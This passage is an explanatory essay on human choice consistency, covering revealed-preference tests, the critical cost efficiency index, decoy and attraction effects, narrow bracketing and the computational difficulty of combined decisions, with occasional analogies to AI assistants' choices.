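| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
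|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

On the first day, she could have bought the second day's basket for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, she must like the first basket more than the second. By the same reasoning, her purchase on the second day implies she likes the second basket more than the first. So no utility function that always ranks more fruit higher can fit both purchases.

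The general rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket X when basket Y costs no more, the purchase counts as evidence that X is at least as good as Y for that shopper. These comparisons can be chained, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A shopper violates the axiom if their purchases rank X at least as high as Z in this way, but they buy Z when X is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function explains them all, given that more of any good is always better. Without that condition, indifference between all baskets would explain any purchases.

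Most people break the rule somewhere, so researchers usually report how badly they break it. Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is calculated by cutting every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. If the shopper's budgets were 90 per cent of what she spent, or $9, she could still have bought the other basket for $8 with a dollar to spare, so the contradiction would remain. At 80 per cent she would have had $8, exactly the price of the other basket. Neither purchase would then show a strict preference, so the two would be compatible. Her index is therefore 0.8, where 1 means no contradictions. This means, roughly, that her inconsistency could be costing her up to a fifth of her money.

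A dealer could collect some of that waste. The dealer buys two apples and four pears for $8 at the second day's prices and sells them to her for $10 at the first day's prices, then does the reverse with the other basket. The dealer makes $4 on her $20 of spending, which measures the size of the money pump.

### Dutch adults and their budgets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) wrote *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published the following year. They gave a budget test to 1,182 adults from an online panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. The rate at which they could trade points between the accounts changed every round. At the end, the computer drew one round and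 paid the participant's earnings from it at €0.25 a point.

The average index was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. In an earlier experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 over 50 decisions. In the Dutch sample, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above people with low incomes, and the better educated scored 2.6 points above the less educated. Men scored 2.4 points above women, and the young scored 5.1 points above the old.

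Households were also wealthier when a more consistent person managed their finances, by 15 to 19 per cent for each standard deviation in the index. The link hardly weakened when Choi and colleagues allowed for past income and other differences between households. They took this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. Wealth is a demanding test of that ability, since it results from countless decisions in many settings. But the study compared households at a single point in time, and an unmeasured factor could make people both richer and more consistent.

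Poor decisions can still earn a high consistency score. Someone who always put every point into the first account would have a perfect index of 1, even though on many rounds that account was more expensive and the other would have paid more with the same probability. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's decisions a mirror image with the two accounts swapped, then recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Much of the apparent consistency therefore fitted goals that few people would defend, or a failure to notice that the two accounts were interchangeable.

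### Does the score describe the person?

If consistency is a general ability, someone who scores well once should score well again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested this with eight sets of data from more than 1,600 people, including the Dutch study. They split each Dutch participant's decisions into halves and compared the two scores. Reliability was 0.503, on a scale where anything under 0.5 is poor and good starts at 0.75. In one of their own experiments, 148 people shared money with their best friend at changing rates, and each saw the choices in three formats: a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles. The underlying task was the same, but agreement between a person's scores on the three displays was only about 0.4.

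Careless slips don't seem to explain this, since letting participants revise some of their choices made their scores neither higher nor more reliable. Nitsch and colleagues suspect that most people score high and so differ too little for the test to tell them apart. Assuming that everyone was average predicted a person's later score better than their earlier score did. The index therefore fails as a test of character, but the high scores are good news for a definition of agency, because they mean that within a task like this most people come close to having a utility function. The low reliability doesn't refute the wealth result either, since noise in a measurement usually hides a link rather than creating one. But it makes the index a shaky basis for calling one person more of an agent than another.

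A harder test compares people's choices in an experiment with their everyday purchases. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two years of till records from a supermarket chain in southern China and a budget test taken by 1,055 of the chain's regular customers. The records covered how much meat and how many vegetables each customer bought per month, and at what prices. The budget test had 22 rounds and used two accounts, much like the Dutch test. Average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the test and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between customers' two scores was close to zero. It was also close to zero with three other measures of inconsistency.

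Scores on different laboratory tasks correlated more strongly. A further 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Supermarket scores barely correlated across kinds of food and correlated only weakly across years, at 0.11 to 0.19. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about the shoppers' preferences, such as that people buy more of everything as they spend more, these supermarket correlations rose considerably, but the correlation between supermarket and experimental scores did not.

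So the ability that Choi and colleagues had in mind, if it exists, does not transfer easily from the on-screen experiment to the supermarket. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills. Season, time of day and discounts affected consistency at the supermarket, while practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability affected it in the experiment.

None of this directly measures whether people want the same things in both places. Each score comes from choices within a single setting, so a shopper could score 1 in the test and 1 at the till while weighing her goals quite differently in each. Suppose the woman with the apples and pears made her first purchase at a street market and her second in a supermarket. She would get a perfect score on each shop's records, and the contradiction would show only if someone combined them.

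### Consistent within a context

*Local Choices* (Vlaev, 2018) argues that people in general are like this shopper. Their choices are often consistent within a context but unstable between contexts. Vlaev thinks this is because people don't carry a finished list of preferences around with them. Someone looking at a shelf of cameras works out on the spot what matters, using the cameras in front of her and whatever comes to mind. In another shop she would compare different cameras and remember different things, so equally good reasoning could lead her to want something else.

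Vlaev attributes much of the instability to an inability to judge absolute amounts. He thinks people can tell that one thing is better or bigger than another, but have no inner scale for how good or big it is. This fits the experiment in which digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for chocolate and wine. Participants had no firm idea of what a bottle was worth, so an arbitrary number could move their starting point, but from there they responded sensibly to differences in quality and quantity. In another of his examples, what people will pay in a laboratory to avoid an electric shock depends on how painful the last few shocks were and how much money the experimenter has just given them. The same account would explain why adding a decoy to a menu can change which of the other options people choose.

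Vlaev goes further and doubts that a preference ordering covering all contexts makes sense. It would have to include preferences between novels a person hasn't read and foods she has never tasted. He also sees no point at which the list of details relevant to a choice would be complete. For example, an observer can explain why a polite guest won't take the last apple by adding good manners to her goals. But she may then take it because she remembers that everyone else at the table dislikes apples, or because she decides to repay an earlier rudeness.

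*Local Choices* is a review and a proposal, with no new experiment. Its claim that people are consistent within contexts becomes true by definition if every reversal counts as proof that the context changed. Vlaev accepts that his view needs a theory of when contexts shift. He surveys candidates, including models in which people compare options one feature at a time, but does not settle on one. Without such a theory, researchers have to specify what they will treat as one context before they look at the choices. Chen and colleagues did so, in effect, when they treated the supermarket and the experiment as two settings. Their results give Vlaev's view partial support at most, because they also found only modest agreement within each setting, and because they compared how consistent people were rather than what they preferred.

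Vlaev expects a person's rankings to correlate across contexts, and thinks behaviour seems stable in familiar surroundings because the same contexts recur. Researchers who find that a language model's choices shift with the task face a similar question about how much carries over from one task to another.

### How much coherence people could satisfy

A definition that required perfect consistency would disqualify most people even within one simple task. Only 28 per cent of the shoppers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had no contradictions over 22 rounds. Even with a threshold of 0.95, which researchers have used, about a third of the Berkeley participants and the average Dutch adult would fail. The results also depend partly on the length of the test, because more rounds offer more chances for contradictions, and it would be odd for a person's status as an agent to depend on that.

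Comparison with chance is a better guide. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choices in their experiment, the simulated choices scored above 0.9 only 1.5 per cent of the time. They also shuffled each person's own choices between rounds and checked whether the real order scored clearly better than the shuffled ones. It did for 77 per cent of people in the experiment, but for only 23 per cent of the same people buying meat and vegetables. It seems unlikely that the rest had no goals when they shopped. Birthday dinners, a full freezer or a week away from home can all change how much meat someone buys in a month, so the monthly totals of a shopper with steady goals could look almost random. Doing no better than chance on one set of data is therefore weak evidence that a person has no goals.

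In the budget tests at least, people respond to costs and rewards in a roughly orderly way while the setting stays the same. A definition of agency could reasonably require that much, but not that people weigh their goals identically everywhere, since there is little evidence that they do. It would also have to allow some self-defeating behavior. Someone who locks her savings away on Monday and pays a penalty to withdraw them on Friday is wasting money by her own standards, but nobody would conclude that she isn't an agent.

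A person's goals must still last at least from one occasion to the next of the same kind, because goals that changed with every slight change of setting would be no more useful for predicting behavior than a lectern's supposed desire to stay put. It is harder to tell from the human evidence whether goals must also be consistent across different kinds of occasion, because the budget studies scored each setting separately and Hartshorne and May did not measure goals.

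## Choices that reverse when a decoy option is added

Suppose the booking site shows the travel assistant a fast ticket, which costs $120 and takes two hours, and a cheap ticket, which costs $40 and takes five. The site then adds a third ticket, which costs $130 and takes two and a half hours. Nobody has a reason to buy it, because the fast ticket is both cheaper and quicker. Yet experiments with gambles and consumer goods suggest that adding it would make a person more likely to buy the fast ticket. They also suggest that if the third ticket instead cost $45 and took five and a half hours, the person would become more likely to buy the cheap one.

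Psychologists call the third ticket a decoy. Someone who switches because of a decoy violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change a preference between the existing options. A chooser who values each option separately and takes the most valuable one always obeys this rule, so many researchers have taken decoy effects as proof that people do not maximise value. But there is now a serious argument that a chooser who has one fixed goal and makes errors in calculation ought to respond to decoys.

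### Attraction, compromise and similarity

The psychologist Douglas Wedell published a much-used set of decoy experiments in 1991. Participants chose between gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 83% | $12 | $9.96 |
| Riskier | 67% | $15 | $10.05 |
| Decoy for the safer gamble | 78% | $10 | $7.80 |
| Decoy for the riskier gamble | 62% | $13 | $8.06 |

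Each participant saw the safer and riskier gambles twice, once with each decoy. Each decoy had a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the gamble it accompanied, but beat the other gamble on either chance or prize. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 20 per cent of choices reversed in the expected direction, with participants taking the safer gamble beside its decoy and the riskier gamble beside its own. Fewer switched the opposite way. Noise alone, the simplest of the four explanations of the assistant's two tickets, would make both kinds of switch equally common. When Wedell used a decoy that favoured neither gamble, the difference in frequency disappeared.

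In the attraction effect, a decoy draws choices towards the option that beats it. Joel Huber and two colleagues reported the effect in 1982. They asked 93 people to choose one option from each of several pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and other products, and two weeks later gave them the same choices with a decoy added. The share of choices going to the option that beat the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

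A third option can shift choices even when it is as good as the others. If a 50 per cent chance of $20 is added to Wedell's two main gambles, all three pay about $10 on average, and the 67 per cent gamble becomes the middle option. People tend to choose an option more often when it is in the middle, which is called the compromise effect. In the similarity effect, the added option closely resembles one of the originals, as an 82 per cent chance of $12.20 would resemble the safer gamble. People then choose the safer gamble less often relative to the riskier one.

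An early explanation of the attraction effect was that people want a choice they can defend to the experimenter, and pointing out that it beats another option is an easy defence. This may contribute to the effect but can't fully explain it, because researchers have also found it in monkeys, cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*).

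### What a chooser can learn from a decoy

Howes and colleagues start from a chooser who wants the gamble with the highest average payout but cannot calculate it exactly. For a gamble with chance p and prize v, the chooser's calculation gives

M = pᵅ × U(v) + random error

where U(v) is how much the chooser values the prize, and α allows for people who treat a chance as larger or smaller than it is. In the simplest case, α is 1 and U(v) is just v, so M is the true average payout plus an error. The safer gamble might seem to be worth $8.50 on one occasion and $11 on another.

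The chooser also compares the gambles one feature at a time. For each pair, it notes which has the better chance of winning and which has the bigger prize, or that they are about equal. Three gambles give six such comparisons. Some of these may be wrong too, but their errors are at least partly independent of those in the calculation. For example, someone who multiplies 0.83 by 12 incorrectly can still see that 0.83 is more than 0.67.

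Finally, the chooser combines the calculations and the readings with what it knows about gambles in general to estimate each gamble's average payout, then picks the gamble with the highest estimate. The decoy affects these estimates because it changes where the other gambles rank.

As a simplified example, suppose the chooser cannot calculate and knows only that chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and prizes evenly between $0 and $20, with no link between the two. On average, the largest of three such numbers lies three-quarters of the way up the range, the middle one halfway and the smallest a quarter. With the 78 per cent decoy, the safer gamble has the best chance and the middle prize, so the chooser estimates its value at 75 per cent of $10, or $7.50. The riskier gamble has the worst chance and the biggest prize, which gives 25 per cent of $15, or $3.75. With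 the 62 per cent decoy, the safer gamble has the smallest prize and its estimate falls to $3.75, while the riskier one has the middle chance and its estimate rises to $7.50. Without a decoy, the two estimates are equal.

Howes and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on chances and prizes. In this version, the chooser knows only that the values of three options, A, B and D, come from the same distribution, so all six rankings are equally likely. If the chooser then learns that B is better than D, three rankings remain, from best to worst: B, A, D; B, D, A; and A, B, D. B beats A in two of the three, so the probability that B is better than A rises from one half to two-thirds.

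The proof works only if D is an ordinary option that nobody designed as a decoy. Suppose a seller picks A or B by tossing a coin and then adds a slightly worse copy of it. Learning that B beats D now reveals only that the coin picked B, so the probability that B is better than A stays at one half. Experimenters and some shops construct decoys in much this way. Someone who arranges a menu can therefore exploit a habit that serves a chooser well when the options have not been arranged.

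### Why the chooser who reverses earns more

Reversals in Wedell's experiment had almost no effect on the value of the choice, because the two main gambles were worth almost the same. To find out whether using the order of features generally leads to better choices, Howes and colleagues simulated millions of choices among three randomly drawn gambles. One chooser used only its calculations and so ignored how the options compared. Another used only the order of features, and a third used both.

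When the calculations contained no error, the chooser that used both and the one that only calculated did equally well, since each always found the best gamble. As the errors grew, the two choosers earned less, but the earnings of the one that used both fell more slowly, so it made more money even though it violated independence from irrelevant alternatives.

Unlike in randomly drawn gambles, the attributes of real options are usually related. Big prizes tend to be unlikely, and good products tend to be expensive. The simulated reversals persisted when probability and prize size had a strong negative correlation, and dropped sharply only when that correlation fell below about −0.9. At −1 every option is worth the same, so the decoy's rank provides no useful information.

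Howes and colleagues matched Wedell's results to within about 1.2 percentage points on average by adjusting three numbers in their model, two for the kinds of error and one for the weighting of probabilities. Having three adjustable numbers makes a close fit easier to achieve. In a stricter test, they fitted the model only to the switches in the unexpected direction and used it to predict the rest. It correctly predicted which decoys would cause reversals, but the predicted effects were larger than those seen in people.

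Nobody could work out the ideal estimates in their head. The program that computed them needed at least a billion simulated choices. The argument doesn't depend on people doing this, because even a rough way of combining comparisons with calculations can do better than either alone, and it will also produce reversals.

The account implies that reversals should become rarer as the gap in value between the main options widens, because a rough calculation is enough to detect a big difference. It also has to explain why decoys have less effect on people in a hurry. In one experiment, attraction and compromise effects were smaller when people had two seconds to look at the options than when they had eight. The model reproduces this if hurry makes people misread the order of features, but more error in the calculations makes reversals more common. The result gives the account only modest support,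 because it is not obvious why time pressure should disrupt a comparison of 83 with 67 more than a multiplication.

### A program that learned to compare

Chen, Chang and Howes (2020), in *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the chooser always makes every comparison. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. At each step the program could compare the chances or prizes of two gambles, calculate the value of one gamble, or stop and choose. It earned 10 points for a right choice and lost 10 for a wrong one. Comparisons and calculations were unreliable and carried a small penalty, so the program had to learn how much checking was worthwhile.

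After three million training samples, the program chose better than versions that could only compare or only calculate. It also showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects with a single set of parameters. People had shown the same three effects when judging which of three suspects was most likely to have committed a crime. On Wedell's gambles, decoys shifted the program's choices where they had shifted people's, and the neutral decoy had no effect.

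When the researchers made comparisons less reliable, the program compared less and calculated more, and when they made calculations less reliable, it did the reverse. When they raised the penalty for both, it gathered less information, and the decoys had less influence. This suggests a better explanation of time pressure, which is that a hurried person may make fewer comparisons rather than misread the order of features.

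Chen, Chang and Howes adjusted the errors and penalties until the three effects resembled the human ones, which left the penalty for a comparison at a tenth of the penalty for a calculation. An ordinary computer could multiply 0.83 by 12 exactly, so the decoy would not help it. The experiment is relevant to AI systems only where an option's value is hard to work out, as it would be for an assistant comparing job offers or repair plans.

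Nobody programmed the reversals. The program was rewarded only for finding the best gamble, and it learned to let its choices depend on the menu because that helped. A definition of agency that required independence from irrelevant alternatives would count the version that could only calculate as more of an agent than this one, although that version was worse at finding the best gamble.

### How much people give up for a decoy

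A habit can help on average and still lead to losses in particular cases. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, looked for such losses by giving one of the two main gambles a higher expected value than the other. In their first experiment, 47 students and staff saw chances and prizes as grids of coloured squares. Decoys shifted choices when the gambles' expected values were equal or 3 points apart, but not reliably when they were 6 or 9 points apart.

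A second experiment used percentage differences. One group read the gambles as sentences, and the effect shrank steadily as the gap grew:

| Better gamble's advantage in average payout | Attraction effect |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| 20% | Yes |
| 100% | Yes, but only after excluding people who often chose the decoy |
| 300% | No |

With a 100 per cent advantage, the better gamble was worth twice as much as the worse one. For example, a participant might choose between a 12 per cent chance of 83 points and a 48 per cent chance of 42. Some people moved towards the worse gamble when a decoy made it look good. Another group, who saw the gambles as grids, still showed some effect at a 300 per cent advantage, though this too depended on the exclusions.

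The noise account predicts this decline, but so does almost any theory in which a decoy tips a close decision, so the decline is weak evidence for that account over the others. The persistence of the effect is harder to explain, because a reversal between gambles when one is worth twice the other would make sense on the noise account only if people's estimates were very rough. That is possible with unfamiliar grids and no time to calculate, but less plausible for people reading two numbers with no time limit. Participants received £7 or course credit for taking part, so some may not have tried very hard. Farmer and colleagues conclude that the effect violates the axioms of value-maximising models and can lead to worse outcomes, but that the habit behind it may still be the best one for a chooser with limited abilities.

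### Wheels, bottles and mouldy oranges

Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran 38 studies for *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) and concluded that decoys produce the attraction effect mostly in experiments that describe the options in numbers. When they gave the odds as a percentage, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When they showed the same odds as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24 per cent without the decoy and 26 per cent with it. A second set of gambles gave a similar result.

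In the 27 studies where people could see, taste or touch at least one feature of the options, no decoy had a significant attraction effect. Adding a mouldy orange to a choice between an apple and an orange left the orange's share almost unchanged. When diluted grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, was added to a choice between grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53 to 39 per cent, just short of statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues use the term "repulsion effect" for a shift away from the option that beats the decoy. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably.

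A reply, *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argues that these failures are unsurprising, because a decoy matters little when people have stronger reasons for their choice or don't notice that one option is better than another. On the noise account, the fruit decoy fails for a similar reason, since most people already know how much they like oranges and learn nothing from seeing that one is better than a mouldy orange. But if decoys work only when people are unsure of their tastes, decoys can't explain much of the inconsistency in everyday shopping.

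Decoys can attract choices even when the options are shown as pictures. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed about 1,500 people photographs of olive oil bottles, with bigger bottles costing more. Adding a big, partly filled bottle raised the share choosing the full big bottle from 42.5 to 69.9 per cent, and adding a small, partly filled one raised the share choosing the full small bottle from 57.5 to 80.1 per cent. Across their experiments, decoys drew choices towards the similar but better option when the pictures showed quantities, such as size or distance, and away from it when the pictures showed qualities, such as colour or shape.

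This pattern partly supports Howes and colleagues. Their chooser learns from a decoy by seeing which features are larger, and people can rank bottles by size but cannot rank green above red. The wheels are harder to explain, because they also show a quantity, and Farmer and colleagues found the effect when they showed odds as grids. The repulsion effects are also a problem, because a chooser in the model has no reason to avoid an option that beats a similar one. Perhaps people treat the two similar options as one category, so the bad one makes the good one seem worse. That could be sensible, because a mouldy orange is some evidence about the other oranges in the bowl. The two-thirds proof excludes such evidence by assuming that one option's value gives no information about another's.

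Hasan and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and asked people to choose between apartments. They found the attraction effect whether the apartments were described with numbers or bar graphs, but its strength depended on the order in which the options appeared. If people mostly compare neighbouring items, the order could determine which comparisons they make. Two people with the same goal and the same options could then choose differently because a web page listed the options in a different order.

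### When the menu is evidence about the world

In the model, the chooser already has every relevant fact and learns from the decoy only because it cannot process those facts precisely. People can also learn new facts from a menu. A buyer who has never heard of total harmonic distortion, a measure of a sound system's quality, can judge a system's figure mostly by comparing it with the figures for the others on the shelf. If the shop adds a system with a much worse figure, the buyer may reasonably rate the others higher.

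To test whether such inferences account for a reversal, psychologists asked people to set salaries for applicants to a job that used an unfamiliar programming language. One applicant had written 70 programs in the language, while the other had written 10 but had better grades. People who saw both applicants offered more to the one with 70 programs. Among people who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with 10 programs offered more.

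The researchers also asked these people how many programs a typical applicant would have written. The answers depended heavily on which applicants they had seen. The researchers then gave these estimates to new participants, who each evaluated a single applicant without seeing the original menus. The salaries they assigned reversed in the same way. The menus had changed what people believed about typical applicants, and those beliefs were enough to change the salaries. This is the pattern one would expect from a stable goal and new information, as when the strike warning makes the assistant buy the fast ticket.

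Wording can carry information in the same way. People like a treatment better when they hear that it has an 80 per cent survival rate than when they hear that it has a 20 per cent mortality rate. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but speakers don't choose between them at random. They tend to mention mortality when a treatment kills more patients than usual, and to use positive terms for things they favour, so a listener who notices this can learn something from the choice of words. Wording that an experimenter assigns at random carries no such information, but participants usually don't know it was assigned that way.

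Such inferences also explain part of the attraction and compromise effects. They cannot easily explain Wedell's results with gambles, because the odds and prizes were all stated and a gamble's payout doesn't depend on the other options. For those results, the argument has to rest on imprecise calculation.

### Reversals that noise does not explain

Preferences can also reverse without a decoy. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) compared bets that offered a good chance of a modest prize with bets that offered a small chance of a large one. People often chose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a similar difference between choices and prices among customers at a Las Vegas casino.

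Suppose someone prices the large-prize bet at $11 and the likelier bet at $9, but prefers the likelier bet when choosing between them. A dealer can sell her the large-prize bet for $11, swap it for the likelier one, and buy that back for $9. She has lost $2 and has no bet. Random errors in her estimates would produce some reversals like this, but about as many in the opposite direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, whereas people choosing have no natural starting point. In the model of noisy calculation, it makes no difference whether someone is asked for a price or a choice.

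Phantom decoys, which are attractive options that nobody can have, are also a problem for the model. An example is a sold-out ticket that is both cheaper and faster than the fast one. The model predicts that people will avoid the option that the phantom beats. One experiment with lotteries found this, but experiments with consumer products mostly found the opposite. In the larger of these, 79 of the 262 participants moved reliably towards the option that the phantom beat, and only 27 moved away from it. The result can also depend on whether people know beforehand that the phantom is unavailable, which the model cannot represent. Howes and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also have not yet explained why people treat gains and losses differently.

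*Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) describes the trader Nick Leeson, who hid his losses at Barings Bank and took bigger and bigger risks to win the money back. As the losses grew, he accepted bets that he would earlier have refused, until he had lost £827 million and the bank collapsed. His attitude to risk changed because the point from which he counted gains and losses had moved. The menu of options had not changed, and better arithmetic would not have kept his attitude steady.

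Glimcher nevertheless thinks that many inconsistencies of this kind may have the same cause as the noisy ones. Precise calculation uses energy, so beyond some point greater consistency isn't worth the extra energy it requires. A brain that saves energy by registering values relative to a reference point, rather than on a fixed scale, will sometimes reverse its choices when that point moves. This would explain why evolution left people prone to such reversals, but it would not make Leeson's bets a good way to pursue any goal he had.

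## Many decisions at once and the limits of computation

People can also defeat their own purposes by making reasonable choices one at a time. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions and asked them to look at both before choosing. In one, the students could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain (84 per cent) and most took the risky loss (87 per cent). Adding up the two decisions shows what is wrong with that pair:

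| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% |

Both pairs have the same odds, and the unpopular pair is $10 better whether the gamble is won or lost. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles to another 86 students, all of them chose the better one.

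A 25 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, so the students who took $240 instead gave up $10 to avoid a risk. In the other decision, both options cost $750 on average, but these students chose the gamble and so took on a risk as large as the one they had paid $10 to avoid.

Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means making each of several linked decisions as if the others did not exist. Someone who brackets broadly compares whole combinations of choices. The size of the effect seems to depend on the stakes. Tversky and Kahneman saw a similar pattern with real payoffs, but when the economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the problem for money in 2009, only 28 per cent of people chose the worse pair, and 11 per cent chose the better one. Everyone else's choices are weak evidence either way, because they could result from narrow or broad bracketing.

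### Testing how people combine decisions

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that could show whether people consider multiple decisions together or separately. About 300 students at two Canadian laboratories each took part in one of three experiments, which had five rounds each. A round had one or two parts, printed on separate pages, and participants knew how many parts there were before they began. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and based the payment on the sum of its parts.

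In one round of the investment experiment, participants had 10 tokens to divide between two assets. Each token in the first paid $1 if a die rolled low (1 to 3), and each token in the second paid $1.20 if it rolled high (4 to 6). On another page, they had 16 tokens to divide between two assets that paid $1 per token on the same two outcomes. Someone who considered both pages together could guarantee $14 by putting all 10 tokens from the first page on a high roll, then 14 of the other 16 on a low roll and 2 on a high one. The most common answer balanced each page separately, with 4 tokens on low and 6 on high on the first page, and 8 on each on the second. This pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one, so these participants took more risk and would earn less on average, $13.60. Only one of the 99 participants came close to the safe $14.

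Some pages came up again in other rounds. A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way each time, while a broad bracketer should adjust to what is on the other page. For one repeated page, 54 of the 99 made exactly the same division both times and 76 were within one token. The simplest test of consistency is whether someone chooses the same way from the same options. People who ignore the rest of the problem therefore do better on this test than people who take it into account.

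The experiment on sharing shows how this can mislead an observer. Participants divided money between two strangers, again over two pages. The broad bracketers split the money $14 to $2 on one page and $0 to $12 on the other, so each stranger got $14 in total. The narrow bracketers split the money roughly equally on each page. Both groups cared about equality, but an observer who saw only one page would credit only the narrow bracketers with that goal.

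In the third experiment, Ellis and Freeman set the goal themselves. Participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, and the formula for their pay rewarded having plenty of both:

pay in dollars = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

In one round, the best plan was to buy only apples on one page and only oranges on the other, which gave 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56. A narrow bracketer who optimized each page separately got 9 apples and 11 oranges, worth $15.96. Across all the two-part rounds, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers. A participant who wanted more money had no reason to prefer the smaller basket, so narrow bracketing was a mistake here rather than a difference in taste.

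Allowing for a few small slips, between 40 and 43 per cent of participants across the three experiments were consistent with narrow bracketing, and at most 16 per cent with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman also matched each participant to the best-fitting model, penalising models that would fit almost anything. By that measure, 74 per cent of people bracketed narrowly, 13 per cent broadly and 6 per cent somewhere in between.

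Inattention explains only part of this. In follow-up experiments online, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts before choosing. More people looked at both, but only a few more bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to combine the parts but did not combine them. Combining two parts takes only a few sums, but Tversky and Kahneman suspected that in practical problems such as choosing investments, people could not combine their decisions without a computer even if they wanted to.

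### Choice as a computation

Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need thirteen days for fifty decisions and about 40 trillion years for a hundred. A narrow bracketer, who considers each decision separately, has only 200 options to evaluate for a hundred decisions.

There might be a much faster way to find the best combination than checking every one. The economist Modibo Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asked for which goals a faster method can exist. He models choice as a computation by a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine takes in a description of the options and outputs a choice. The decision-maker faces a series of decisions, each with its own short list of lotteries, and the lotteries in different decisions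 can depend on the same events, as two investments can both depend on the weather.

A way of choosing is tractable, in Camara's sense, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description, such as its square or cube. If the time grows with the cube, going from fifty decisions to a hundred multiplies the work by eight, whereas for a method that checks every combination, it multiplies the work by about 10¹⁵. The definition is broad enough to include methods that are useless in practice, such as one whose time grows with the hundredth power.

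Some goals let a chooser take the decisions separately without losing anything. This is so when the utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms with one term for each decision:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the outcome of the first decision, x₂ is the outcome of the second, and so on. With such a goal, the best choice in one decision doesn't depend on what happens in the others, so narrow bracketing is the right way to pursue it.

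Camara's Theorem 1 concerns symmetric utility functions, whose value does not depend on which decision each outcome came from. He proves that maximising expected utility for such a function is tractable only if the function is additively separable, and is NP-hard otherwise. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can also solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so the theorem assumes that P and NP are different. Nobody has proved this, but 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists polled in 2018 believed it.

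An office sending people to a meeting can face a choice this hard. Suppose it needs at least one person to arrive, and each person can go by train or coach. It has a list of equally likely disruptions and knows which two possible bookings would get through each one. A landslide, for example, might stop everyone except Ann if she takes the train and Bob if he takes the coach. The office wants to choose bookings that get someone there in as many of these cases as possible. Its goal is symmetric, because it doesn't matter who arrives, but not separable, because a second arrival adds nothing.

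If "A is true" means that Ann takes the train and "B is false" means that Bob takes the coach, the landslide becomes the condition "A is true or B is false". Choosing the best bookings is then a logic puzzle called MAX 2-SAT, in which the aim is to satisfy as many two-part conditions as possible. Computer scientists showed in 1976 that no polynomial-time method solves every such puzzle unless P equals NP. An office that could always make the best bookings in polynomial time would have such a method. Camara found a translation of this kind for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

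### An investor who cares about total income

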